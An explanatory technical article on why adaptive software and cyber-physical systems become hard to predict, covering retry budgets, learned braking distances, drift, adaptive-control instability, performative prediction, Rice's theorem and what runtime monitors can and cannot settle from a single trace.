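# Why adaptive software and cyber-physical systems become hard to predict, and what runtime verification can guarantee

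## Adaptive systems, monitors and conditional guarantees

Adaptation is a change that a system makes or receives to its own parameters, structure or model while it is in service. For example, a cloud service adds servers when demand rises, and a robot revises its estimate of how well its wheels grip the floor. Many adaptive systems are also cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment such as an aircraft, a robot or a power grid. A bad adaptation in these systems can do physical harm.

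Adaptation keeps a system useful when conditions change, but it also makes engineers' knowledge of the system less reliable, because their tests and proofs from before delivery apply to a version that no longer runs. One response is runtime verification, in which a program called a monitor checks a record of the system's actual execution against a precise requirement. A monitor's guarantees hold only under certain conditions, and a change in the system or its surroundings can violate those conditions without any visible fault.

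### The adaptation loop

Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, divides a self-adaptive system into two parts. The managed system does the work that users want. The managing system watches it and changes it, in a loop of four steps: monitor the system and its environment, analyse the situation, plan a change, execute the plan. The steps share a store of knowledge, usually models of the system and its surroundings. The scheme goes back to IBM's work on autonomic computing, which Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess described in 2003 and which took the body's autonomic nervous system as its pattern. (The loop's "monitor" step gathers data in order to change the system. A monitor in runtime verification gives verdicts, and the two need not share any code.)

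A program that sends requests to a remote service may retry those that fail, because some succeed on the next try. But if the service is overloaded, each retry adds to the load, so a sensible program changes its number of retries as failures come and go. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, provides client libraries that do this. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, a client makes at most three attempts per request by default and has a budget of 500 tokens. A retry after a transient error, such as a lost connection, uses 14 tokens. A successful retry returns those 14 tokens, and a request that succeeds on the first attempt adds 1. The client stops retrying when the budget runs out and resumes when successes refill it.

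AWS says the budget starts to drain at about 22% failures. Assuming that each attempt fails independently with the same probability p gives roughly this figure. A request then earns 1 token with probability 1 − p, loses 14 with probability p²(1 − p), when only the third attempt succeeds, and loses 28 with probability p³, when all three fail. Gains and losses balance at p ≈ 0.215. Now suppose the same code faces clustered failures, so that a request that fails once fails three times. If a share q of requests fails this way and the rest succeed at once, gains and losses balance when 28q = 1 − q, so the budget drains once q exceeds 1/29, about 3.4%.

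The physical example is a warehouse robot that learns its own braking distance. How much clear floor does it need? *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives a verified minimum distance to a stationary obstacle in terms of the current speed v, the maximum acceleration A, the braking deceleration b and the controller's longest cycle time ε. In the worst case the robot has just begun to speed up. It accelerates for one full cycle, covering vε + Aε²/2, and then brakes from the speed v + Aε, which takes a further (v + Aε)²/(2b). The sum rearranges to

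d = v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

A robot with v = 2 m/s, A = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s needs 1.31 m of clearance from an obstacle. The design fixes A and ε, and a sensor measures v, but b varies with the load, the floor and the wear on the brakes, so the robot learns it. After each stop, the software divides the square of the initial speed by twice the braking distance and moves its estimate of b towards the result. An estimate that is too high is dangerous because the robot then keeps too little clearance. If the brakes deliver only 1 m/s², the robot needs 2.41 m, and if it still keeps 1.31 m it can strike the obstacle at about 1.5 m/s.

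The scope of ISO 3691-4, the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, as published by Austrian Standards, states that the condition of the operating zone significantly affects safe operation. Loads also matter. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) cites an experiment in which allowing for the motion of a liquid load lengthened the stop to 0.87 seconds and cut the tilt to 5.3 degrees. The experiment used a fixed arm, so the figures do not carry over to a moving robot, but a moving robot's stopping also depends on its load.

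### Where change comes from

The retry budget and the braking estimate are examples of a system changing itself. Such a system can log every change it makes, but it can adapt only within limits. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (2023) ties those limits to the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the designers built the system. Outside that domain, when the system faces a new goal or an unforeseen context, self-adaptation is not enough and the system itself has to evolve.

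Makers also update systems in service, though an update at least has a date and a version number. In May 2026 AWS announced new retry rules that raised the number of tokens a transient retry uses from 5 to 14, and it made them the default on 10 November 2026. With three attempts and the other rules as above, the tipping point at 5 tokens is a failure rate of about 32%. An application whose own code has not changed may therefore stop retrying at a failure rate it used to tolerate.

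The environment can also drift without warning while the software stays the same. For example, a floor may be slipperier after resurfacing, or a remote service may move to weaker hardware. The change may be sudden, gradual like wear, or seasonal.

When a system predicts an outcome y from an input x, it matters whether the distribution of inputs P(x) or the relation P(y | x) has changed. In input drift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. For example, the robot carries heavy pallets more often, but a pallet of a given weight still lengthens the stop by the same amount. *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of weather, which alters the data but not what a car is. In relation drift, P(y | x) itself changes, so identical inputs may correspond to different labels at different times (*Drift Happens*, 2026). For example, once the robot's brakes are worn, its stops are longer than they were last month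 at the same speed and load.

Papers use the names for drift inconsistently. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) criticizes the interchangeable use of "data drift" and "concept drift", and *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. The practical difference is in detection. A program can detect input drift from inputs alone, but detecting relation drift without input drift requires observing outcomes. *Time to Retrain?* finds that many methods advertised for concept drift cannot detect it in that case. The robot observes an outcome at every stop, whereas a program that predicts which machine part will fail next year has to wait for one.

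The distinction between the two also depends on the sensors. If the robot measures floor grip, a wet floor is a new input value and the relation still holds. Without that sensor, the same wet floor counts as relation drift.

### What "predictable" can mean

In the strict sense, a system is predictable if engineers can state in advance exactly what it will do. Henzinger (2008), in *Two challenges in embedded systems design*, suggested formalising predictability in this spirit, as a form of determinism. Stankovic and Ramamritham (1990), in *What is Predictability for Real-Time Systems?*, had earlier used a weaker definition for real-time systems, whose correctness depends on when results arrive as well as on what they are. They required only that one can show that the requirements hold, subject to any assumptions made. Their simplest example is a system that starts to service every interrupt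 within 30 microseconds, which fixes the maximum delay but not the exact one. They thought that a large adaptive system, such as a team of mobile robots on Mars, could not give a 100% guarantee for every task. They kept that guarantee for critical tasks and proposed success rates for the others, for instance that 97% of non-critical tasks with hard deadlines finish in time.

Adaptation can make a system's exact behavior unpredictable while leaving its bounds and rates predictable. Nobody can say in advance how many attempts a given AWS request will get, because that depends on the client's recent history, but no request gets more than the configured three. The client waits a random delay of up to 50 ms before the first retry of a transient error and up to 100 ms before the second, so the total wait is at most 150 ms and averages 75 ms when both retries happen. The 150 ms bound holds only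 if the remote service does not send its own waiting instruction, which can add up to five seconds to each delay.

Adaptation does not always preserve a bound. The AWS libraries also have an optional "adaptive" mode, which slows a client down when the service signals overload and can delay even the first attempt. AWS advises against it for applications that need predictable latency on the initial request.

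Whether a bound holds under drift also depends on where it comes from. The limit of three attempts is written into the code, so drift cannot change it. An engineer can similarly restrict the robot's learned value of b to between 1 and 2 m/s², and then at 2 m/s the robot always keeps between 1.31 m and 2.41 m clear. But this bounds only the software's behaviour, and whether the robot stops in time still depends on the floor. Rates are usually more vulnerable to drift than either of these limits, because engineers estimate them from past operation, which becomes misleading when conditions drift.

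### Traces, properties and verdicts

A trace is the recorded sequence of events or states of one execution. A property is a precise statement that a trace either satisfies or violates, such as "no request gets more than three attempts" or "every stop from speed v ends within v²/4 metres of where the brakes came on". The monitor reads the trace as it grows. Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) give it three possible verdicts: true (satisfied), false (violated) and a question mark (undecided). A fourth attempt on any request permanently violates the retry property. Until that happens, the verdict stays undecided, however long the system has behaved well, because it is still running. For some properties, no monitor can ever reach a definite verdict, and theorems identify which ones.

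A monitor's verdicts can also depend on a model of the system. In one of Bollig's examples, the model permits ordinary events, then exactly one special event, which is either harmless or an error, and after that only ordinary events forever. The property is that no error ever occurs. Once the harmless event appears, the monitor can return "satisfied", because the model excludes any later error. If an adaptation makes a later error possible, the verdict is wrong even though the monitor computed it correctly. A monitor is therefore called sound if its definite verdicts are never wrong, provided its observations and assumptions are right.

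*Runtime Verification Based on Executable Models* (2013) points out that a tester constructs inputs, applies them and inspects the results, whereas runtime verification checks whatever execution occurs. Model checking, a common method of proof before deployment, examines all executions that a model of the system allows. Runtime verification examines one, and *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), the report of a European research network, says that it accepts limited coverage in return for very precise information about the system as it actually ran.

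This trade looks better for an adaptive system, because the tested and modelled versions may both be out of date, while the trace always comes from the version now running. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) argue from the same premise in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* that evidence must be gathered for as long as the system operates, partly from offline analysis and partly from the running system. The drawback is timing, since a monitor reports a violated stopping distance only after the robot has overshot. Engineers therefore often add an automatic response, such as a monitor-triggered switch to a simple, separately verified fallback controller. Monitoring with such a response is called runtime assurance.

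### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, state how a proof reaches the real world. Write m for the model and x for the material that engineers used at design time, such as training data or test logs. Write w for the real system, e for the environment it operates in, and u for all four together. An abstract guarantee Ĝ is a property proved of m and x. An operational guarantee G is a claim about w and e that observation could refute. An assumption A is a condition on u that may turn out true or false. Then

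(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G),

where ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model has the property and the assumption is true, the real system has the property in its real environment.

For the robot, m contains the equations of motion with b = 2 m/s², and x is the log of stops used to estimate b. Ĝ is the statement that a robot which keeps the distance d never hits a stationary obstacle. A is the statement that the real brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², that the controller never takes longer than 0.1 s and that the sensors detect the obstacle in time. A change while the robot is in service alters w or e. If the robot installs a new estimate or its maker ships an update, w changes, and unless somebody revises m, the proof is about a different machine. If the floor gets wet, e changes. In each case the proof is still valid and Ĝ is still true, but A may have become false.

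A conditional guarantee does not imply that a system is unsafe when its assumptions fail. A robot whose brakes have faded to 1.9 m/s² will not necessarily hit anything, especially with three metres of free floor ahead, but its operators have lost their reason to expect safety. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that, in machines containing large general-purpose neural networks, a verified property of one network gives practical assurance only when engineers connect it to the requirements of the whole system.

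Some assumptions are easy to monitor. The stopping property above, v²/4 metres from speed v, restates the assumption b ≥ 2 as a property of traces, and the robot can check it during harmless stops, before one on which safety depends. A harder example, from Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, is the assumption of no distribution shift, meaning that data in operation follow the same distribution as the data from design time. Conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set error margins that hold with a chosen frequency, needs this assumption, and when it fails the stated frequency is no longer reliable. Statistical tests can refute the assumption but cannot establish it. Monitoring also does not remove every assumption, since a brake monitor relies on the sensor that measures distance.

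Evidence about all this comes in several kinds, which can answer different questions.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | What must hold, or cannot hold, in every execution of a model that meets the stated assumptions? |
| Laboratory and simulation experiments | How often does a monitor catch a violation, and how often does it raise a false alarm, when the experimenter controls the change? |
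| Flight tests and operating records | Do monitors and fallback controllers work on real equipment, and how often do they step in? |
| Incident reports | Which assumption failed in service, and what followed? |
| Surveys and regulation | Which assumptions do engineers state and check, and what must a maker show when an approved system changes? |

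## Proofs that adaptation can make a stable system unstable

Adaptation can make a system fail even when no component is faulty. The clearest proofs come from adaptive control, the branch of engineering in which a controller changes its own settings, or gains, while it runs. They show that connecting a stable machine in a loop with an adjustment rule that works on the designer's model can produce a response that grows without limit.

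### A larger command is enough

In the late 1950s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised an early adaptation law for aircraft autopilots, now known as the MIT rule. The designer supplies a reference model, which computes how the aircraft should respond. The rule adjusts a gain in the direction that reduces the squared difference between the actual response and the model's.

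Take a machine (a "plant", in control engineering) whose output y responds to its input u according to y″ + y′ + y = u. Engineers write this plant as 1/(s² + s + 1), where s stands for differentiation over time. It is stable: under a constant input the output swings a few times and settles at the input's value. The controller multiplies the command r by a gain θ, so u = θr. The reference model is the same plant with θ fixed at 1. For a constant command the model's output settles at r, and the rule reduces to

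θ′ = −g·r·e, with e = y − r,

where the adaptation gain g sets how fast θ moves.

If the plant responded instantly, y would equal θr and the rule would become θ′ = −g·r²(θ − 1), which brings θ to 1 for any positive g. The real plant takes time, and its error obeys e″ + e′ + e = r(θ − 1). Differentiate once, insert the rule for θ′, and the result is

e‴ + e″ + e′ + g·r²·e = 0.

The error dies away if every root of s³ + s² + s + g·r² has a negative real part. By the Routh condition, all roots of a cubic s³ + as² + bs + c with positive coefficients have negative real parts exactly when ab > c. Here a = b = 1 and c = g·r², so the loop is stable only if g·r² < 1.

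At g = 0.1, a command of r = 1 makes gr² equal to 0.1, and the loop is stable. A command of 3.5 raises gr² to 1.225, and the error oscillates with an amplitude that doubles about every 14 seconds (if time is in seconds). The loop becomes unstable above r = √10, or about 3.16, so tests with commands up to 3 would not reveal the instability. Those tests would be enough for a fixed gain, because this plant's response to 3.5 is just 3.5 times its response to 1. The adaptive loop doesn't scale this way because the command multiplies both the plant's input and the update. At 1 radian per second, the plant lags by a quarter of a cycle and the update adds another quarter, so each correction arrives half a cycle late and acts in the wrong direction.

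One repair is to divide the update by 1 + r². The condition becomes g·r²/(1 + r²) < 1, which holds for every constant command if g is at most 1. But if the real plant amplifies its input k times, the left side is k times larger and may exceed 1. Engineers usually use adaptive control because they do not know k.

### The dynamics that the model leaves out

By 1980 control theorists had proved that families of adaptive controllers were stable from any starting state. The proofs require the designer to know how many poles and zeros the plant has, which roughly means how many lags lie between its input and its output. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues objected that a real machine always has more lags than its model. They built a counterexample and published it again in a journal article in 1985.

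Their designer believes that the plant is 2/(s + 1), a single lag with a time constant of one second. The true plant is

2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The extra factor has poles at −15 ± 2i. Its transients fade with a time constant of 1/15 second and it passes steady signals unchanged, so tests with slow inputs would barely reveal it. The reference model is 3/(s + 3). The controller applies u = k·r − K·y, and the adaptation law changes both gains by k′ = r·e and K′ = −y·e, where e is now the model's output minus the plant's. On the designer's plant, k = 1.5 and K = 1 would match the model exactly. The simulation starts near those values, at k = 1.14 and K = 0.65.

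With the gains held fixed, the true loop has the characteristic polynomial s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K. The Routh condition for stability is K < 17.03, so the starting value looks very safe. At that limit, the loop would oscillate at √259, or about 16.1, radians per second. At this frequency, the real plant inverts its input for every stable K, so the output goes down when the command goes up.

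Rohrs and colleagues chose the command r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. With the starting gains, the plant inverts the oscillating part and shrinks it to about 7% of its size, while the model's output has a small component in step with the command. The product r·e, where e is the model's output minus the plant's, is therefore positive on average over a cycle (about 0.18), so k rises. On the plant the designer assumed, a higher k would reduce the part of the error in step with the command, but here it enlarges the inverted output and so increases the error. The product y·e is negative on average, so K rises too.

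The gain can drift even when the error does not grow. Suppose the error is a·sin ωt and the signal that multiplies it is b + c·sin ωt. Their product contains ac·sin² ωt, which averages ac/2. The adaptation law integrates this product, so the gain grows like (ac/2)t although both signals stay bounded. Rohrs and colleagues proved this for the standard law and extended the argument to the other algorithms of the time. In their simulation, the gains grew linearly until the loop abruptly went unstable, at values that were still safe according to a linearised analysis. When the command's sinusoid was at 8 radians per second, the system settled. This is probably because the inverted component disappears at that frequency once K passes 3.8, whereas at 16.1 radians per second it persists up to the stability limit.

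Tiny disturbances also destabilised the loop. A sinusoidal disturbance of amplitude 5.59 × 10⁻⁶ at the critical frequency did so when the command was a constant 0.3, and a constant disturbance of 3 × 10⁻⁶ did so with no command.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use any of these algorithms with confidence. The existing proofs were valid, but their assumption about the plant's lags was false for real machines. There had been earlier warnings. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists a published example of such instability from 1979, and Nguyen, in *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited*, connects the early doubts to the crash of an X-15 hypersonic aircraft.

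### Quiet drift and bursting

In the run with the constant disturbance, the output appeared settled for a long time while K kept changing. This is possible because the command r is constant. On the designer's plant, the output settles at 2kr/(1 + 2K), which equals r whenever k = K + 0.5. The correct gains, k = 1.5 and K = 1, satisfy this condition, but so do k = 20.5 and K = 20, which make the loop with the true plant unstable. The steady error is zero for every pair that satisfies the condition, so no error arises to counter a slow push towards the unstable gains.

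Nguyen gives an example in which the gain diverges even as the output improves. A first-order plant is subject to a fading disturbance, and its output decays as (1 + t)^(−5/12). The adaptation law integrates the square of this output, and that integral grows without bound. After 5,000 seconds the output has dropped from 1 to about 0.03, and the gain has reached roughly −190.

In bursting, parameters drift until the system briefly loses stability, and the resulting large signals push them back. For example, the unstable plant x′ = x + u with the controller u = −Kx needs K above 1 to be stable. Suppose the gain follows K′ = x² − 0.01K, where the last term is a leak, a standard safeguard against runaway gains that pulls K slowly towards zero. From x = 1 and K = 0, x rises to about 1.4, K shoots up to 2.4, and x collapses. With x near zero, only the leak acts, and K falls below 1 after about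 90 seconds. By then x is so small that it takes another two minutes to regrow, and then it jumps to about 0.7. Later bursts get smaller in this noise-free model. Noise in a real system would make each burst come sooner.

A monitor that checks only x would report no violation for more than three minutes. A monitor that checks whether K exceeds 1 could raise the alarm about two minutes before the burst, but only if the designer knows that 1 is the limit.

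### Three replies and their assumptions

Slow adaptation gives the plant time to respond before the gains change much. It also helps the system tolerate delays. Nguyen shows that the delay the standard law can tolerate shrinks to zero as the adaptation gain grows. In one of his examples with very fast adaptation, a delay of 2 milliseconds made the system unstable under the standard law. A modified law tolerated 280 milliseconds, though its output settled at 1.5 for a command of 1.

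However, even slow adaptation can be unstable. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985), in *On a stability criterion for continuous slow adaptation*, derived the stability boundary for periodic signals. For a single gain, the criterion multiplies the signal's energy at each frequency by the in-phase part of the loop's response at that frequency, then sums the products. Sufficiently slow adaptation is stable if the sum is positive, but if the sum is negative, adaptation is unstable however slow it is.

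The criterion explains part of the Rohrs result. If K is held at 0.65 and only k adapts, the steady part of the command contributes +0.078 and the sinusoid −0.104, so the sum is negative. Any sinusoid at 16.1 radians per second with an amplitude above about 1.6 makes the sum negative. The theorem assumes a stable plant and a signal that does not depend on the adapting gains. In adaptive control the signals do depend on them, so the result holds only near a known solution. A designer can filter out the frequencies at which the response opposes the input, but this again requires knowing the fast dynamics.

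Another remedy is to keep the input varying persistently, so that the data determine every gain. On the designer's plant, adding a sinusoid to a constant command narrows the possible gains from the line k = K + 0.5 to a single point. But the Rohrs command is also a constant plus a sinusoid, and Kokotovic and colleagues point out that the gains can still drift when too much of the signal's energy is at bad frequencies. The remedy therefore requires someone who can choose the input and knows which frequencies are good.

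Projection limits the gains by shrinking the update as a gain moves beyond an inner range and stopping it at an outer bound. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues (2011), in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, proved that this confines the gains however large the error becomes. To show that the other signals also stay bounded, they assume that the controller can measure the plant's full state, that the ideal gains lie within the bound, and that the unmodelled dynamics are weak enough to satisfy an explicit inequality.

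Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, applied projection to the Rohrs plant with k fixed at 1.5 and K limited to 16.7, just under 17.03. Every signal stayed bounded, and when they removed the limit the simulation went unstable. However, the bounded system could still track the model poorly. Under the Rohrs command, K reached its limit after about 23 minutes and stayed there, and at that value a constant command produces less than a tenth of the output that the model calls for. Under a constant command of 10, K cycled, repeatedly leaving the limit and returning to it.

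The bound depends on the fast dynamics. If wear made the neglected part of the plant half as fast, with poles at −7.5 ± i, the Routh condition would lower the limit on K from 17.03 to 9.6. A projection bound of 16.7 would then let the gain drift into the unstable range. The survey *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) treats unmodelled dynamics as a considerably harder problem than bounded disturbances.

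For some plants, no adaptation law works. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Stabilization with an Unknown Growth Exponent*, studies the plant yₜ₊₁ = a·yₜᵇ + uₜ + wₜ, where yₜ is the state, uₜ is the control input and wₜ is a bounded disturbance. If the controller knows b and must learn only a, stabilisation is possible exactly when b < 4. The rough argument is that the controller can estimate a from the last observation only to within an error proportional to 1/|yₜ₋₁|ᵇ, so the next state can be as large as a constant multiple of (|yₜ|/|yₜ₋₁|)ᵇ. If the logarithm of the state grows by a factor z at each step, then z² = b(z − 1), which has a real solution only for b ≥ 4.

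When b is also unknown, Liu proves that the limit falls to 3√3/2, about 2.6. The kind of uncertainty matters more than its size, since a controller can handle a plant whose exponent is either 2.9 or 3.1, but no controller can handle every exponent between 2.9 and 3.1. These are worst-case results over all disturbances within the bound, and many physical forces grow more slowly than the limits allow. Air drag, for example, grows roughly with the square of speed.

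### Retraining on data that the model has changed

Retraining a statistical model can create the same kind of feedback loop. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence the outcome they predict. In its example, a bank expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. The next training set contains the effects of the last model, which look to the bank like drift from outside.

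Suppose 10% of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no defaults, and each predicted percentage point adds e points to the real rate. Each retraining fits the latest data exactly, so the next estimate is e times the last one, plus 10. Starting from 0 with e = 0.5, the estimates run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and settle at 20, where prediction and outcome agree. With e = 1.2, they run 10, 22, 36.4, 53.7, 74.4 and 99.3, then reach the 100% limit. The same recurrence describes other loops in which a response strengthens its own cause, such as retries to an overloaded cloud service.

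The general condition for convergence uses three numbers. The sensitivity ε bounds how far the data distribution moves per unit of change in the model's parameters. The smoothness β bounds how fast the slope of the training loss changes when the parameters or the data change. The third number, γ, is the loss's minimum curvature. If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. For squared error in the bank example, β = γ, so the condition is e < 1.

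Perdomo and colleagues also show by counterexample that convergence can fail if any of the conditions is missing. In one counterexample, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists.

The theorem assumes exact retraining on unlimited data and a population that always reacts to the same model in the same way. With finite samples, retraining provably converges to a small neighbourhood of the stable point under the stricter condition ε < γ/(2β), given enough data in each round. Drift that the model does not cause violates the assumption of a fixed reaction and can leave an error that retraining never removes. A stable model is also not necessarily the best one. In the paper's coin-flip example, the stable parameter is μ/(1 − ε), while the parameter with the lowest error on the data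 it induces is μ/(1 − 2ε).

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) gives a condition of the same form for neural networks, with the distance measured between predictions instead of parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that retraining on a mixture of past data has the same stable points as retraining on only the latest data. In the bank example with e = 1.2, averaging the last two rounds of data only slows the eventual growth from 20% to about 13% per round.

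### Why no procedure can judge every update

A person can analyse the equations of the loops above, but a software update may replace a program with any other program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether that program has the property.

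A version of the argument applies to the warehouse robot and the property "never commands more than 2 m/s". If a checker could decide whether any given update has this property, it could also decide whether any program M halts. We could write an update that drives the robot normally, within the limit, but also runs one step of M in each control cycle and commands 3 m/s if M ever finishes. This update has the property exactly when M runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts, so no such checker can exist.

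Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. He fixes a rule that turns each program into its successor and asks for which programs the successor has a given behavioural property exactly when the original has it. If the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, the answer does too. Rice's theorem then makes the question undecidable, provided that the rule breaks the property for at least one program and that the program that never returns anything lacks the property both before and after the rewrite.

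He concludes that lasting certification is available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. This goes further than his theorem, which rules out a single procedure that works for all programs but not a proof about a particular system or family of changes. For example, the robot's maker can pass every speed command through a final, unchangeable step that caps it at 2 m/s. The property then holds however the rest of the software changes, as long as no update can alter or bypass that step.

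For a similar reason, Rice's theorem does not apply to restricted changes. If an update may only move the braking estimate b between 1 and 2 m/s², one proof can cover the whole interval. If the system has finitely many states, a program can in principle check them all, although there may be too many to check in practice. The theorem also does not cover properties of the code's structure, such as its length. For unrestricted updates, a checker can remain sound by rejecting every update it cannot verify, but it will then reject some harmless ones too.

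### How often instability happens

A counterexample proves that at least one combination of plant, input and starting state fails. Rohrs and colleagues also expected practical systems to become unstable with high probability, because every machine has unmodelled dynamics and small disturbances. Their mathematics includes no probability distribution over machines or inputs, so it cannot be used to calculate that probability or a typical time to failure.

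The time to failure varies widely even for the one plant they chose. When Nguyen simulated their command with both gains adapting, the instability appeared within a 20-second run. When Hussain and colleagues simulated it with only K adapting, the gain took 23 minutes to reach its bound. Hussain and colleagues also swept the input frequency from 16.1 down to 2 radians per second from six starting conditions. K ended at its limit in three runs, reached the limit but later settled back inside in one, and never reached it in two. Because the starting conditions were hand-picked, these results can't show how often adaptation destabilises working machines, and estimating that requires operating records.

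## Proofs about what one execution can settle

When a monitor gives a verdict, it has read only the beginning of one execution. Logicians have proved which properties a monitor can settle from that beginning, regardless of its speed or memory. These limits also apply to systems that never change. They matter more for adaptive systems because engineers work around many of the limits by relying on what they know about the system, and that knowledge can become false when the system changes during operation.

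### Refuting and confirming

A monitor can soundly return "satisfied" once every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the property, and "violated" once every possible continuation violates it. Until then the verdict is "undecided".

"No request gets more than three attempts" is a safety property, meaning a property of the form "nothing bad ever happens". A finite trace can refute it but never confirm it, because a violation could still come later. Formally, every trace that violates a safety property has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property.

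Co-safety properties have the form "something good eventually happens", for example "the robot eventually reaches its charging dock". Reaching the dock confirms the property permanently. Until then, nothing refutes it, so the verdict is still undecided even after a month.

"Every request is eventually answered" is a response property, and a finite trace can neither confirm nor refute it. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a short proof. Any finite trace can be followed by only answers forever, which satisfies the property, or by only requests forever, which violates it, so a monitor can never reach a definite verdict. Even a server that has ignored ten thousand requests in a row has not yet violated the property. Amjad and colleagues checked their definitions and proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a proof.

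Properties that no monitor can settle are common. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on a set of formulas in linear temporal logic, a standard notation for properties of traces. They found that 44% of the formulas were not monitorable. Their monitors instead give four verdicts at once, on progressively weaker versions of the property. For "the drone is always stable", the versions require stability at every moment, at every moment after some point, at infinitely many moments, and at least at one moment. After a shaky take-off and a steady climb, the monitor reports the strongest version as violated, the weakest as satisfied, and the middle two as undecided. Under this four-verdict approach, all the formulas in the set are monitorable.

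But the gain can be small. For the response property, the weakest version requires only one moment when there is no request or an answer comes later. The first event that isn't a request satisfies it, and the three stronger versions stay undecided forever.

### Five levels of guarantee

Researchers disagree about what "monitorable" means. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, sort the definitions by what each requires of the monitor. Their monitor may accept or reject a trace, but it must do so after finitely many events and can't take a verdict back. The table gives their five levels, each of which includes the requirement above it. Its examples concern a system whose three events are failure, success and recovery.

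| Level | What the monitor must do | A property that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Never give a wrong verdict | Recovery occurs only finitely often |
| Informative | Reach a verdict on at least one trace | The second event is a success, or recovery occurs infinitely often |
| Persistently informative | After every finite trace, still be able to reach a verdict on some continuation | Failure never occurs and eventually success is reached |
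| Partially complete | Reject every violating trace, or accept every satisfying one | Failure never occurs |
| Complete | Reject every violating trace and accept every satisfying one | Only trivial properties |

Soundness alone is a weak requirement, because a monitor that never gives a verdict is sound for every property. For "recovery occurs only finitely often", no sound monitor can do better. Any verdict must come after finitely many events. If the monitor accepts, recoveries could continue forever, and if it rejects, they could stop, so either verdict could be wrong.

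The informative example adapts a counterexample from Amjad and colleagues. The monitor accepts if the second event is a success. Otherwise it can never reach a verdict, so the operators gain nothing by keeping it running.

A monitor can do more with the property "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", because a failure at any time violates it. But the monitor can't detect the violation when a system only ever recovers, because a success could always still follow. It also can't confirm that a trace satisfies the property, because a failure could still come after the success.

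A sound and complete monitor exists only for a property that every trace satisfies or every trace violates. If the empty trace, in which nothing has happened yet, satisfies the property, a complete monitor must accept it. Verdicts are irrevocable, so the monitor must also accept every continuation of the empty trace, which means every trace. Since the monitor is sound, every trace then satisfies the property. By the same argument, if the empty trace violates the property, every trace does.

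The argument treats a finite trace as a possible whole execution. If all executions were infinite, a sound and complete monitor could decide the property "the first event is a success" after one event. When finite executions are included, a system that stops before its first event violates the property, but a monitor that has seen no events can't reject it because a success might still come. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, the longer journal article by Aceto and colleagues, defends including finite traces because this avoids assuming that a system never stalls, deadlocks or goes silent. A robot that freezes halfway through a software update would violate that assumption.

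According to the article, a monitor must catch every violation if it checks the input that an untrusted component sends to a critical one, but a weaker guarantee is enough if it only supplements testing as a way to find bugs.

Combining monitorable requirements can produce one that isn't monitorable. Amjad and colleagues give the example of "b occurs infinitely often, or the second event is an a" and "b occurs infinitely often, or the second event is not an a". A monitor can settle each property on some traces, but requiring both is equivalent to "b occurs infinitely often", which a monitor can never settle. For infinite traces, Amjad and colleagues prove that any finite combination of persistently informative properties with "and", "or" and "not" is also persistently informative. This doesn't extend to infinite combinations. "The robot makes at least n deliveries" is monitorable for each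 n, but requiring it for all n means requiring infinitely many deliveries, which a monitor can never confirm or rule out.

### What a deadline changes

Adding a time limit turns a response property into a safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of availability, the requirement that nobody is denied a resource forever. No finite trace refutes it. If the requirement is instead that nobody waits longer than a fixed time, the first wait past that limit refutes it.

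Adding a deadline changes the property, though. With a limit of one second, an answer after 1.1 seconds violates the deadline but still satisfies the original requirement. Someone also has to choose the limit, and a suitable limit can become unsuitable when the system adapts. For example, the AWS client's waits between attempts can grow from milliseconds to seconds once the remote service starts sending its own wait times. A monitor with a one-second limit will then report violations even if every request succeeds on the second or third attempt.

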